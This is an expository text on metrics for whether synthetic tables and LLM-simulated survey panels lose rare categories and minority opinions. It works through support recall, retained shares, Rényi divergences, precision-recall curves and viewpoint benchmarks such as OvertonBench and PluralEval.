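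*Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (Yavo, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) counts missing categories both ways. Its zero-coverage rate is the fraction of a column's categories that never occur in the synthetic table. It also adds up the missing categories' shares of the real data. One of the two generators tested dropped categories from four columns of a credit card table and one column of a census table. The dropped categories made up 0.058 percent and 0.003 percent of the real data, equivalent to about 17 of 30,000 credit card clients and one or two of 48,842 people in the census table. These shares are tiny, but any analysis of those categories in the synthetic data would find no one in them.

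They repaired the tables by retraining a copy of the generator on the real records in each missing category, then swapping ten rows from that copy into the table. The average Jensen-Shannon distance changed by only 0.0245 and 0.0093. They report that the repair recovered every missing category, which was guaranteed because the procedure repeats until none is missing.

A generator can have a small average error in its category shares and still miss many categories. In *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets*, Escudié, Barnes and colleagues (2026) tested seven generators, using data that included one million German cancer cases with 718 categories in ten columns. TableDiffusion had a slightly smaller average error than CTGAN (0.0073 against 0.0087), but it produced only 70 percent of the real categories, averaged over the columns, while CTGAN produced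 all of them. A third generator, PGM, did well on both measures, with an average error that rounded to zero at four decimal places and no missing categories.

### Survey panels in which nobody picks an option

Doudkin's panels of up to 500 simulated respondents answered survey questions that allow several answers, so the shares of people choosing each answer can add up to more than 100 percent. The six question sets came from four survey organisations and covered the United States, Britain or the UK, and Germany. Each simulated respondent was a prompt that listed four demographic attributes. The models answered every question set twice, in separate requests, once by picking the options that applied and once by stating a probability for each option.

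The main results come from the three question sets for which the simulated and real populations matched. Two are American, one on media use (5 options) and one on life events (13 options). The third asked Germans to choose up to two of 16 national issues. Three models answered the media and German questions and five answered the life-events questions. Counting each option once per model as a slot gives 3 × 5 + 5 × 13 + 3 × 16 = 128 slots. Committed answers left 66 of them empty, 3 on media use, 36 on life events and 27 on German issues, while stated probabilities left none empty. Across all six question sets, committed answers left 85 of 206 slots empty and stated probabilities again left none.

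Two of the five models left out emergency-room visits, and other common answers were also missing. Three models answered the German questions, and in two of their panels nobody named immigration, which 23 percent of Germans chose. Nobody in any of the three panels named government debt, which 12 percent chose.

Doudkin points out that a panel with such gaps can still have a respectable average error (the mean absolute difference between the human and simulated shares), because losing a low-share option adds little to it. If a panel drops "had a child", which 2.5 percent of Americans reported, the error averaged over the 13 life events rises by at most 2.5/13, or about 0.2 points. The results for committed answers on life events show how poorly average error tracks missing options.

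| Model | Empty options (of 13) | Summed human share of empty options (points) | Average error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 47.3 | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 66.7 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7 | 44.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 | 44.6 | 11.8 |

GPT-4o mini dropped the fewest options but had the second-largest error. The three options it dropped (marrying, having a child and being the victim of a crime) account for only 0.8 of its 11.2 points of error. It also picked too many events, averaging 2.06 per simulated respondent compared with 1.39 for real people. The two Claude models dropped nine options each, but the human shares of the options Sonnet dropped add up to almost 20 points more than those of the other model.

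Average error can even be lower for the method that erases rare answers. For the rarest third of options across all six question sets, committed answers had an average error 4.29 points lower than stated probabilities. One of Doudkin's follow-up tests looked at men aged 30 to 44 in the US South with no education beyond high school, of whom 1.9 percent had recently married. When GPT-4o mini answered as these men, it never picked marriage, an error of 1.9 points. When it stated probabilities, it gave marriage an average of 22.2 percent, an error of 20.3 points. The stated probabilities score better on presence measures, but neither result is very useful for estimating how many of these men had recently married.

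Doudkin calls the summed human share of the options a panel never chose "unexpressed human prevalence". On multi-answer questions, this sum can exceed the fraction of people who chose a missing option, because one person can choose several. On the German questions, the Claude Haiku 4.5 panel never chose 10 of the 16 issues, and the human shares of those issues add up to 108 percentage points. Since each German respondent could choose at most two issues, at least 54 percent of them chose an issue that the panel never chose. The human shares of all 16 issues add up to 192 points, so the panel's support recall, measured in choices rather than people, is 1 − 108/192, or 0.44.

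### How far to trust the empty slots

The 66 empty slots are not independent, because an option counts once for every model that drops it. Across all six question sets, the 85 empty slots involve 33 distinct options, 12 of which every model dropped. Four of those 12 were "none" or "other".

The respondents weren't independent either, because many of them shared a prompt. Doudkin therefore roughly estimated the probability that each slot would be empty by chance, assuming that the model chose the option at the human rate and counting only distinct prompts as separate draws. The probability was below 1 in 1,000 for 34 of the 85 slots, and all of these options had human shares of at least 8.1 percent. It was 5 percent or more for 18 slots, and all of these options had human shares of 4 percent or less. Chance could therefore explain some of the missing rare options but is unlikely to explain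 the missing common ones.

The prompt might also have discouraged rare answers, because it told the model to give answers that were typical and plausible for such a person. Doudkin tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the life-events questions. Eight options were empty whether the prompt included this instruction, omitted it, or instead described one person drawn at random. The original run with the same instruction had left nine empty, so the count varies a little between runs.

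Asking for probabilities almost guarantees that no slot is empty, but a simulated person who states probabilities of 70, 20, 5 and 5 percent might still pick the first option every time. Stated probabilities did sometimes leave slots empty in the follow-up tests. For women aged 65 and over in the South with a four-year degree, GPT-4o mini gave 8 of the 13 life events a probability of exactly zero.

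The paper discloses that Doudkin's employer, Minds AI Labs, has a commercial interest in simulated panels. The study did not test the company's products, and its results reflect poorly on the usual way of validating such panels.

### Questions with only one answer

In the most extreme case of missing answers, a model gives the same reply to a question every time. Williams and colleagues counted the questions where this happened, out of 193 from the World Values Survey. Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini, when given persona prompts describing the group it should answer for, gave only one answer on 6 to 17 questions, with the fewest as a Latin American and the most as a liberal. Versions trained further on each group's Reddit posts did so on 0 to 7 questions.

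The persona prompts reduced the overall variety of answers, but they did not increase the number of questions on which the model gave only one answer. That number was 10 without a persona and averaged 9.8 over the ten personas.

These counts probably understate how many opinions are missing, because they leave out questions on which the model gives, say, two of ten possible answers. Williams and colleagues reversed the order of the answers for half of the draws and found that order strongly affected the model's choices. A model that always picked the last answer on the list would appear to give two different answers only because the order was reversed.

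### Perfect scores for bad models

A model that represents people very badly can still get a perfect score on presence measures. The table below adds three invented models to B and C. One gives B's answers, except that two in every thousand are distrustful. Another picks answers uniformly at random. The last reverses the human shares, so half of its answers are "not at all".

| Model | Shares of the five answers (%) | Support recall | Opinion coverage | Total variation |
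| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 50, 30, 20, 0, 0 | 0.94 | 3 of 5 | 0.06 |
| B with stray answers | 50, 30, 19.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 | 0.058 |
| C | 30, 50, 14, 5, 1 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 | 0.20 |
| Uniform random | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 |
| Reversed | 1, 5, 14, 30, 50 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 | 0.74 |

An opinion counts as covered if it appears even once in the sample. The model with stray answers outputs "not much" once in a thousand draws, while one person in twenty would give that answer, yet its coverage is complete. Larger samples include more of these stray answers, so coverage tends to rise with sample size even if the model doesn't change. Coverage scores from two studies can be compared only if both drew similar numbers of answers.

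Requiring a minimum model share would exclude stray answers, but a single minimum for all opinions can be too high for rare ones. With a minimum of 2 percent, a model that matched people exactly would fail on "not at all", because only 1 percent of people give that answer. The minimum has to be below the smallest human share of interest, or depend on each opinion's human share.

On the German questions, GPT-4o mini had complete coverage but poor accuracy when it stated probabilities for the 16 issues. It left no issue at zero, but its average error was 35.5 points. Its committed answers left nine issues empty but had an average error of 15.0 points. The stated probabilities added up to 760 points, about four times the human total. Doudkin also found 15 slots across the six question sets in which every simulated respondent picked the same option. Presence measures count those options as covered,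 even though everyone who would not have picked them is missing.

### Pairing recall with precision

The usual remedy for a measure that rewards saying everything is to add one that penalizes saying things nobody believes. Precision is the fraction of the model's answers that match an opinion people hold:

precision = Σ q, over the opinions with p > 0.

Wu and Bodhwani use a version that counts each opinion once, which they call validity. It is the fraction of the views expressed by the model that people hold. They pair it with coverage because a system could otherwise look more pluralistic by producing more views, including unsupported ones.

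Suppose the vaccine question listed ten answers, five of which nobody held. A model that picked uniformly among the ten would have a support recall of 1.00 but a precision of 0.50. A model that always gave the answer "completely" would have a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.50. Only a model that gave all five answers that people held and no others would score 1.00 on both.

The two kinds of error trade off in synthetic tables. Escudié and colleagues pair coverage with Invented, the proportion of generated values that never occur in the real data. They computed Invented for pairs of columns because every generator produced only valid categories within a single column. On a US census table with 2.5 million records, the generator CTGAN reproduced every pair of categories found in the real data, but 0.53 percent of the pairs it generated were invented. Another generator, TVAE, invented only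 0.05 percent of its pairs but missed 7 percent of the real ones.

However, precision does not distinguish the five models in the table. People hold all five listed opinions about vaccines, so every model has a precision of 1.00, including the one that answers at random. Precision is also 1.00 for any survey question where every option got at least one response. It is more useful for free text and combinations of answers, where a model can more easily produce something that nobody would say.

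Precision can also fall when a model expresses a very rare opinion that people do hold. If one person in 1,000 holds a view, a survey of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of including no one who holds it. The view would then count as a false positive if a model expressed it.

Even where precision works as intended, precision and recall don't measure whether the model gives each opinion at the right rate. Some newer measures try to do this. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025), standard coverage for numerical data checks whether at least one synthetic record lies close to each real one. A variant called clipped coverage counts the nearby synthetic records and caps how much each group can contribute, so a single stray record no longer counts as full coverage. Precision-recall curves go further by comparing the human and model shares.

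## Measures of how much of each opinion is left

Support recall counts an opinion as fully kept even if the model hardly ever expresses it. The retained share, q/p, measures how much of the opinion is left. It is 1 if the model gives an answer as often as people do, 0.5 if the model gives it half as often, and 0 if the opinion has disappeared. For "not much" in the model with stray answers, it is 0.1/5, or 0.02.

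### The smallest retained share

A question with five answers has five retained shares. The simplest summary is the minimum over all opinions whose human share reaches a stated threshold:

smallest retained share = min q/p, over the opinions with p ≥ threshold.

With a threshold of 1 percent, all five vaccine opinions count. The table gives their retained shares for B, C and the three flawed models that had perfect support recall.

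| Model | Completely | A lot | Somewhat | Not much | Not at all | Smallest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.43 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B with stray answers | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.60 | 1.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Uniform random | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.43 | 4 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Reversed | 0.02 | 0.17 | 1 | 6 | 50 | 0.02 |

C has the highest minimum, 0.60, but that value comes from the most popular answer, so a low minimum is not in itself evidence that a rare opinion has shrunk. A researcher who cares only about rare opinions can leave out the common ones. Among opinions held by fewer than 10 percent of people, the minimum is 0 for B and 1 for C. It is 4 for the random model, because the minimum does not penalize overstatement.

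If r is the smallest retained share over all opinions, the model's answers have the same shares as a mixture that gives a randomly chosen person's answer with probability r and otherwise draws from another list of shares. For C, r is 0.6 and the other list is 0, 80, 14, 5 and 1 percent. B has no such mixture for any r above zero, because some of the randomly chosen people would give distrustful answers, which B never gives.

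The negative logarithm of the smallest retained share is a member of a known family, the Rényi divergences. Each member has an order, α:

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ p^α q^(1−α).

As van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, explain, the formula approaches KL(P‖Q) as α approaches 1. As α grows without limit, it approaches

D_∞(P‖Q) = ln max(p/q) = −ln min(q/p).

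Higher orders put more weight on the opinions that the model understates most, and at infinite order the divergence depends only on the most understated one. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that the divergence never falls as the order rises. For C it is 0.051 nats at order 1/2 (where it is a function of the Hellinger distance), 0.102 at order 1, 0.193 at order 2 and 0.511 at infinite order. For B it is 0.066 at order 1/2 and infinite from order 1 upwards. The negative logarithm of support recall is the divergence of order 0 with P and Q reversed.

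The infinite-order divergence also falls more slowly than KL(P‖Q) as shifts get smaller. If C moved 10 points from "completely" to "a lot" instead of 20, its KL(P‖Q) would fall to about a quarter, from 0.102 to 0.025 nats, but its infinite-order divergence would fall only from 0.511 to 0.223. *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* (2026) explains why. At finite orders, the effects of small gains and losses cancel to a first approximation, which leaves a term that grows with the square of the shift. The infinite-order divergence is a maximum that depends on a single opinion, so nothing cancels and the divergence grows in proportion to the shift.

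The same property makes the minimum very sensitive to rare opinions. Suppose a model matches people's answers except that it halves the share of "not at all", from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and adds the difference to "completely". Its KL(P‖Q) is 0.002 nats, about a fiftieth of C's, but its smallest retained share is 0.5, which is worse than C's 0.6.

Merging answers cannot lower the smallest retained share and may hide a loss altogether. If the survey had combined "somewhat", "not much" and "not at all", the combined answer would have a 20 percent share both among people and in B, so B's smallest retained share would be 1.

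### Relative and absolute floors

A floor turns retained shares into a pass-or-fail rule for a model. A relative floor requires every opinion to keep a stated fraction of its human share. If that fraction is one half, the smallest retained share must be at least 0.5. An absolute floor sets the same minimum model share for every opinion above the threshold. For example, it might require every view held by at least 1 percent of people to make up at least 0.5 percent of the model's answers.

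B fails both of these rules and C passes both. The rules set the same minimum for a view that exactly 1 percent of people hold, but for popular views the absolute floor is much lower than the relative one. It would allow "not much" to fall from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and "completely" to fall from 50 percent to 0.5 percent. The model that reverses the human shares passes the absolute floor, even though it gives the public's most common answer only 1 percent of the time. It fails the relative floor, as does the random model.

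An absolute floor can also be too strict. If a researcher lowered the threshold to 0.1 percent of people but left the floor at 0.5 percent, a model could pass only by giving some views five times their share among people. Setting the floor no higher than the threshold avoids this.

An absolute floor is a reasonable choice when the concern is that users will never encounter a view, because a view at 0.5 percent appears in about one in 200 answers no matter how many people hold it. An absolute floor fits Overton pluralism. A relative floor is closer to distributional pluralism, because it limits how far the model can understate any opinion, common or rare.

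Neither rule measures how badly a model fails. A model that answers "not at all" 0.49 percent of the time fails the absolute floor just as B does.

### Precision-recall curves

Instead of choosing one floor, a researcher can vary it and plot the results. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, define a precision α and a recall β for every positive number t:

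α(t) = Σ min(t p, q) and β(t) = Σ min(p, q/t).

When t is below 1, it acts as a relative floor with partial credit. An opinion with a retained share of at least t adds its full human share to β. An opinion below the floor adds only q/t, so one that is halfway to the floor adds half its human share. Each value of t gives one point (α(t), β(t)), where α(t) is t times β(t), and together the points form a curve.

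At t = 1, precision and recall are both 0.94 for B and 0.80 for C, which is one minus the total variation in each case. As t falls, recall changes as follows.

| t | Recall of B | Recall of B with stray answers | Recall of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

C loses recall at t = 1 only because it gives the answer "completely" too rarely. That answer adds 0.30/t to the total, and its contribution reaches the full 0.50 at t = 0.6. Any model's recall reaches 1 when t equals its smallest retained share. B's recall stays at 0.94, its support recall, however small t becomes. B has higher recall than C when t is above about 0.68, and lower recall when t is below that.

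The curve also distinguishes B with stray answers from a model that expresses every opinion at a reasonable rate. Support recall is the limit of β as t approaches zero, so it is 1.00 for both. At t = 0.6, recall for B with stray answers is still only 0.94.

Sajjadi and colleagues designed the curve for image generators, which researchers often compared by a single score called the Fréchet Inception Distance. One model produced realistic handwritten digits but only some of the ten, while another produced poor digits that seemed to cover all ten, and their scores were similar, at 32 and 29. In a controlled test with a reference set of five image classes, one comparison set had only four of those classes and another had all five plus an extra class. The two sets had similar Fréchet distances but very different curves. The missing class reduced recall, and the extra class reduced precision.

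*Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (Simon, Webster and Rabin, 2019) derives another interpretation of the curve. Suppose someone sees one answer and must guess whether it came from a person or the model. The guesser says "person" when t p is at least q and "model" otherwise. Then β(t) is the probability of mistaking a person for the model, plus 1/t times the probability of mistaking the model for a person. When t is small, the guesser says "person" only for answers that the model almost never gives. For B, these are the two distrustful answers, which identify 6 percent of people with certainty. The guesser mistakes the other 94 percent for the model, so recall is 0.94.

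Many later studies report only the two ends of the precision-recall curve, the highest precision and the highest recall. Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024), in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*, argue for reporting the whole curve. In their example, two bell curves of equal width are both above zero everywhere, so the highest precision and recall are 1 even when the bell curves barely overlap. The ends are also the hardest points to estimate, because they depend on outcomes that samples seldom include.

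Precision-recall curves can also test whether raising the decoding temperature brings back lost opinions. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, found that raising it often reduces recall. In a simplified case they worked out mathematically, recall at low t commonly rises with temperature at first, then falls, and ends up lower than at a temperature of 1. It falls because a high temperature also raises the probability of tokens that make no sense in context. They recommend training a model for recall, then lowering the temperature if it needs more precision.

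The danger is smaller when the model must choose from a list of answers that people do give. If a model's internal probabilities equal P, a temperature of 2 reduces "completely" to 36 percent and raises "not at all" to 5 percent. The smallest retained share is 0.72, and no rare opinion loses any share.

### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a measure that can show how many people hold the opinions a model has cut most severely. For any number N of at least 1, the coverage profile is

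Cov_N = Σ p, over the opinions with p/q ≥ N.

An opinion that has kept a tenth of its human share has a p/q of 10. Despite the name, a lower coverage profile is better. B's profile is 0.06 at every N above 1. C's profile is 0.50 at N = 1.5, because "completely" has a p/q of 1.67, and it falls to 0 at N = 2. The profile for B with stray answers is 0.06 at N = 10, 0.05 at N = 50 and 0 at N = 100.

The coverage profile comes from work on a different problem, how to get a good answer from a language model. One method is to draw N answers and keep the best one, which works only if a good answer is likely to appear among the N. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for this method to succeed.

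KL(P‖Q) and the coverage profile both summarize ln(p/q), computed for the answer of a person chosen at random. KL(P‖Q) is the average of this number over people, and the coverage profile is the probability that it is at least ln N. For C, the number is 0.51 for half of people, −0.51 for 30 percent and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.102, and the profile at N = 2 is 0 because nobody reaches ln 2, which is 0.69. For B, the number is infinite for 6 percent of people, so the average is infinite too, while the profile counts those people as 6 percent.

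The coverage profile therefore depends less on smoothing than KL(P‖Q) does. When a researcher adds 0.5 to every count, B's KL(P‖Q) rises with the number of answers, but its coverage profile at N = 2 is 0.06 whether there are 100 or 1,000 answers. Smoothing still affects the profile at higher values of N. At N = 5, the profile is 0.05 with 100 answers and 0.06 with 1,000.

A small KL(P‖Q) limits the profile. For any N above 2.72 (the constant e),

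Cov_N ≤ KL(P‖Q) / ln(N/e).

C's KL(P‖Q) of 0.102 nats means that at most 7.8 percent of people can hold views that the model has cut tenfold or more, though the actual figure is zero. The bound is much tighter when the model cuts only one opinion. If a model cuts a view held by 5 percent of people a hundredfold and spreads the lost probability proportionally over the other views, KL(P‖Q) is 0.182 nats. The bound at N = 100 is then 5.05 percent, very close to the true 5 percent. A useful guarantee requires a very small divergence. For the bound to ensure that no more than 1 percent of people hold views cut tenfold or more, KL(P‖Q) must be at most 0.013 nats.

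Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which KL improved while coverage got worse. They trained a small language-model-style network to find paths through graphs, which are sets of numbered points joined by links. The correct path followed one rule in 90 percent of the puzzles and the opposite rule in the other 10 percent. The features that distinguished the two kinds were too complex for the network to learn. KL fell throughout training, but the coverage profile improved at first and then worsened in the second half as the network lost coverage of the rarer puzzles. When N was large, the profile was a better predictor than KL of whether at least one of N attempts would be correct.

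A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a network cannot tell the puzzles apart and follows each rule half the time. Its KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and its coverage profile is 0 for any N above 2. If it instead follows the common rule 90 percent of the time, KL falls to 0.33 nats. But the network then gives the correct path for the rarer puzzles only a tenth of the time, so the profile rises to 0.10 for every N from 2 to 10.

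On a single survey question, KL(P‖Q) is lowest when the model matches people exactly, including on rare views, so this result does not mean that reducing it erases rare opinions. The problem arises when an average combines groups that the model fails to distinguish. In the earlier example, 40 percent of a religious minority hold a view that only 1 percent of the whole country holds. If a model gives the national shares for every group, its retained share for this view is 1 nationally but only 0.025 within the minority.

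For most text, researchers can't estimate KL or the coverage profile because they don't know the true probability of each possible response. Estimating them is easier for survey questions with listed answers, because the poll provides an estimate of each answer's probability p.

### Jensen-Shannon on the tail alone

Another approach is to apply an aggregate distance only to the less common answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* did this for models' estimates of how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 airports. It computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each pair of runs separately for the top five airports and for the rest, after rescaling each part to add up to 1. Between the fifth and twentieth runs, the divergence averaged about 0.06 nats for the top five and 0.12 to 0.13 nats for the rest. The estimates therefore stabilised sooner for the top five.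 But these figures compare a model with itself, so they do not show whether either part matched people's choices.

The tail divergence between a model and people can be zero even when rare opinions have almost disappeared from the model's answers. Suppose a model cuts "not much" from 5 percent to 0.05 percent and "not at all" from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. Both opinions have lost 99 percent of their share, but after rescaling they make up 83.3 and 16.7 percent of the tail for both people and the model, so the tail divergence is zero. For B, the divergence is undefined because a tail with a total share of zero cannot be rescaled.

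The tail divergence detects changes in the relative shares of answers within the tail. If a model swapped the shares of the two distrustful answers, the tail divergence would be 0.243 nats, while the divergence over all five answers would be 0.015. But it misses a loss that shrinks every tail answer by the same factor, so a researcher who uses it should also report the tail's total share, known as the tail mass. In the hundredfold example, the loss is clear because the tail mass is 6 percent for people and 0.06 percent for the model. The airport study reports tail mass separately, at 37 to 40 percent of the total.

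*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* warns that rescaling also magnifies noise, because small absolute changes become large relative ones. The result therefore depends on the cutoff. In the last ten runs, the tail divergence was 0.10 nats when the study set aside the top three airports and 0.29 nats when it set aside the top fifteen. Tail mass fell from more than half of the total to about 5 percent between those two cutoffs.

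### The cost of relying on the worst-kept opinion

The smallest retained share is only as reliable as the noisiest ratio used to find it. If a model matches people exactly, a sample of 100 of its answers may well contain no "not at all", which would make its measured smallest retained share 0, the same as B's. In 1,000 answers, "not at all" should appear about ten times, but there is a one in three chance that it appears eight times or fewer. The model would then seem to have lost at least a fifth of that opinion.

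The more questions a survey has, the more likely it is that a low minimum arises by chance. Suppose a survey has 100 questions, each with one answer that 1 percent of people give, and a researcher draws 1,000 answers per question from the perfect model. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the 100 rare answers appears three times or fewer, which would look like a loss of at least 70 percent of its share. A reported minimum therefore needs a confidence limit and the number of opinions it covers.

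Fairness researchers face a similar problem when they summarize how much a model's performance varies across groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries exaggerate these gaps, sometimes even when the model performs equally well for every group. They exaggerate most when some groups are small and their results vary widely by chance. Researchers can reduce this noise by dropping small groups, but that may exclude people who are already marginalized.

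Raising the human-share threshold has the same drawback. At a threshold of 5 percent, B's smallest retained share is 0, because B never answers "not much". At 6 percent, the two erased opinions are excluded and B's smallest retained share rises to 1. C's stays at 0.6, so B now ranks above C instead of below it. Researchers should set the threshold before looking at the results, or report the smallest retained share at several thresholds.

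Averaging over the few opinions with the lowest retained shares is a compromise. The average can treat each opinion equally or weight each one in proportion to the number of people who hold it. The table compares the minimum with both kinds of average. In the last column, the average covers the 10 percent of people whose opinions have the lowest retained shares.

| Model | Smallest retained share | Average of the two smallest | Average for the worst-served 10% of people |
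| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| B with stray answers | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Model that halves "not at all" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

Averaging the two smallest shares reduces the influence of a single noisy ratio but leaves the models in the same order. Weighting by people reduces that influence much further, because an opinion held by 1 percent of people determines only a tenth of the score. The model that halves "not at all" now scores far better than C. However, a model that erased "not at all" would still score 0.90. If the average covered only the worst-served 1 percent of people, that model would score 0, but with 1,000 answers the score would again depend on an opinion expected to appear only about ten times.

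## Coverage of opinions in free text and in whole sets of answers

In a questionnaire, each listed answer counts as one opinion. A chatbot asked about gun control usually writes a few paragraphs, which may express three opinions or none, in words that no survey used. To count opinions in such text, a researcher must first decide which opinions exist and which of them the text expresses. One approach is to build a set of viewpoints from people and check each response against it. Another is to skip categories and measure how close a model's answers are to each person's. Distances can also be used to compare whole sets of questionnaire answers, where a model may lose a combination of views even though it still gives every individual answer.

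### Viewpoints built from people's votes

OvertonBench, in which Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on gun control, has 60 questions, 15 about politics and 45 about values and everyday life. Each of the 1,209 US participants answered three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. For each question, participants wrote a short answer, rated one response from each of eight models, and voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten other participants' answers.

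Participants who vote alike form a cluster, and each cluster counts as one viewpoint. The clustering method, adapted from the online deliberation system Polis, compares two people only on statements that both voted on. It starts a new cluster when someone is far from all existing ones, and merges clusters that are very similar. The researchers ran it with many settings and, for each question, kept the result with the best-separated clusters. This gave an average of 7.1 viewpoints per values question and 9.6 per political question.

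Poole-Dayan and colleagues used votes rather than automatic text comparison so that participants could decide which statements match their own view. On average, participants approved of 85 percent of the statements from their own cluster and 49 percent of those from other clusters. The clusters therefore reflect real disagreement, but neighbouring viewpoints overlap a good deal.

A response represents a viewpoint if the people in the viewpoint's cluster give it an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for how well it represents their perspective. A model's score is the fraction of viewpoints its response represents, averaged over questions. This is a free-text version of opinion coverage. After adjustment for question difficulty, the eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.42. The weighted variant, which counts each viewpoint by its share of participants, averaged 0.48. Even when a viewpoint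 was counted as represented if any of the eight responses represented it, the scores were only 0.69 unweighted and 0.77 weighted.

The unweighted and weighted scores differ widely on the climate policy question, which had four viewpoints. Four of the models each represented only one viewpoint, held by about 5 percent of participants, while OpenAI's o4-mini represented only one, held by 80 percent. All five models have an unweighted score of 0.25, but the weighted score is about 0.05 for the first four and 0.80 for o4-mini.

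Participants saw one response per model, so the benchmark measures how much of the range of opinion a user gets from one answer. A low score does not establish that an opinion has disappeared, because another response from the same model might include it.

### Clusters of one and clusters that are too broad

About 60 people per question is a small sample for finding rare views. If 1 percent of the public holds a view, there is a 55 percent chance that none of the 60 participants holds it. The benchmark then cannot penalize a model for leaving that view out.

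The clustering method could also form a cluster from a single person. On gay conversion therapy it found 13 viewpoints. Two accounted for 82 percent of participants, and the published shares imply that each of the other 11 belonged to one person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet represented only the two larger viewpoints, so it scored 0.15 unweighted and 0.82 weighted. One person's votes are not enough to tell whether that person holds a distinct rare opinion or voted erratically.

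Merging has the opposite effect. Suppose 10 of the 12 members of a cluster rate a response 5, while the other two hold a rarer view that the response ignores and rate it 1. The average is 4.33, so the response appears to represent all 12. A researcher can catch some of these cases by checking the lowest ratings in each cluster as well as the average.

Collecting ratings for every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested an automated judge on the 15 political questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted how a participant would rate a response from that person's written answer and their ratings of the other seven responses. Model scores based on these predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order.

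That figure overstates how well the judge ranks models without human help. Each comparison replaced only one model's human ratings with predictions and kept the human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, partly because the judge ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people ranked it seventh. The judge's correlation with individual ratings was 0.66, barely above the 0.64 from averaging the participant's other ratings.

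### Viewpoints from Reddit and public consultations

Existing discussions can replace a purpose-built study. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,200 Reddit threads for PluralEval, a framework described in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. PluralEval splits the comments into single claims, groups claims that express the same opinion, and automatically checks which groups a model's response covers.

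Coverage fell when the user's message revealed a belief, because the models tended to side with the user. A model may therefore leave out an opinion that it would have included in response to a neutral question.

One of the paper's reviewers objected that PluralEval mostly records whether an opinion is present, so a view from a few comments counts about as much as a popular one. That weighting is useful for finding lost minority views. A more serious limitation is that commenters on a thread are not a sample of any known population. For instance, Reddit's users are disproportionately male, so the share of comments that express an opinion is not the share of people who hold it. Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform.

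Models can also drop minority views from text they summarize. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries of public consultations. For its dataset, DeliberationBank, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion on each of ten questions. Language models summarized these opinions in batches of different sizes. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated a summary for how well it represented them, and for its informativeness, neutrality and usefulness for policy.

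Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on these ratings to score a summary against one opinion at a time, and used it to test 18 language models. The summaries systematically underrepresented minority viewpoints. The models received the opinions as input, so lack of access to them cannot explain the loss.

An average over all contributors would mostly hide this problem, so minority opinions need a separate average, as they do with support recall. The trained judge's scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. At that level of correlation, the judge is more useful for comparing averages over many opinions than for deciding whether one summary includes one rare view.

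### Nearness instead of categories

An embedding model turns a text into a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Texts with similar meanings should lie close together. If a researcher embeds people's answers and a language model's answers, a person whose answer has no language model answer nearby may hold an opinion that the language model never expresses.

The usual definitions of "nearby" come from research on image generators, and *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) reviews them. Nearest-neighbour recall draws a ball around each model answer, just large enough to reach the k-th nearest other model answer. Recall is the fraction of human answers that fall inside at least one ball.

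A single outlying model answer can distort this measure. Suppose all answers lie on a line, k is 1, and the model's answers are at 0, 1, 2 and 50. The answer at 50 is 48 away from its nearest neighbor, so its ball stretches from 2 to 98. A person's answer at 90 counts as recalled, although the closest model answer is 40 away.

Nearest-neighbour coverage draws the balls around people instead:

coverage = (number of human answers with a model answer in their ball) ÷ (number of human answers).

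If two people are at 90 and 91, each has a ball of radius 1 that contains no model answer, so neither is covered. But coverage still tests only for presence, so one stray answer can satisfy it, as it can on a multiple-choice question.

Clipped Coverage gives partial credit. It counts the model answers c in each person's ball, divides by k, caps the result at 1 and averages over people:

uncalibrated score = mean of min(c/k, 1).

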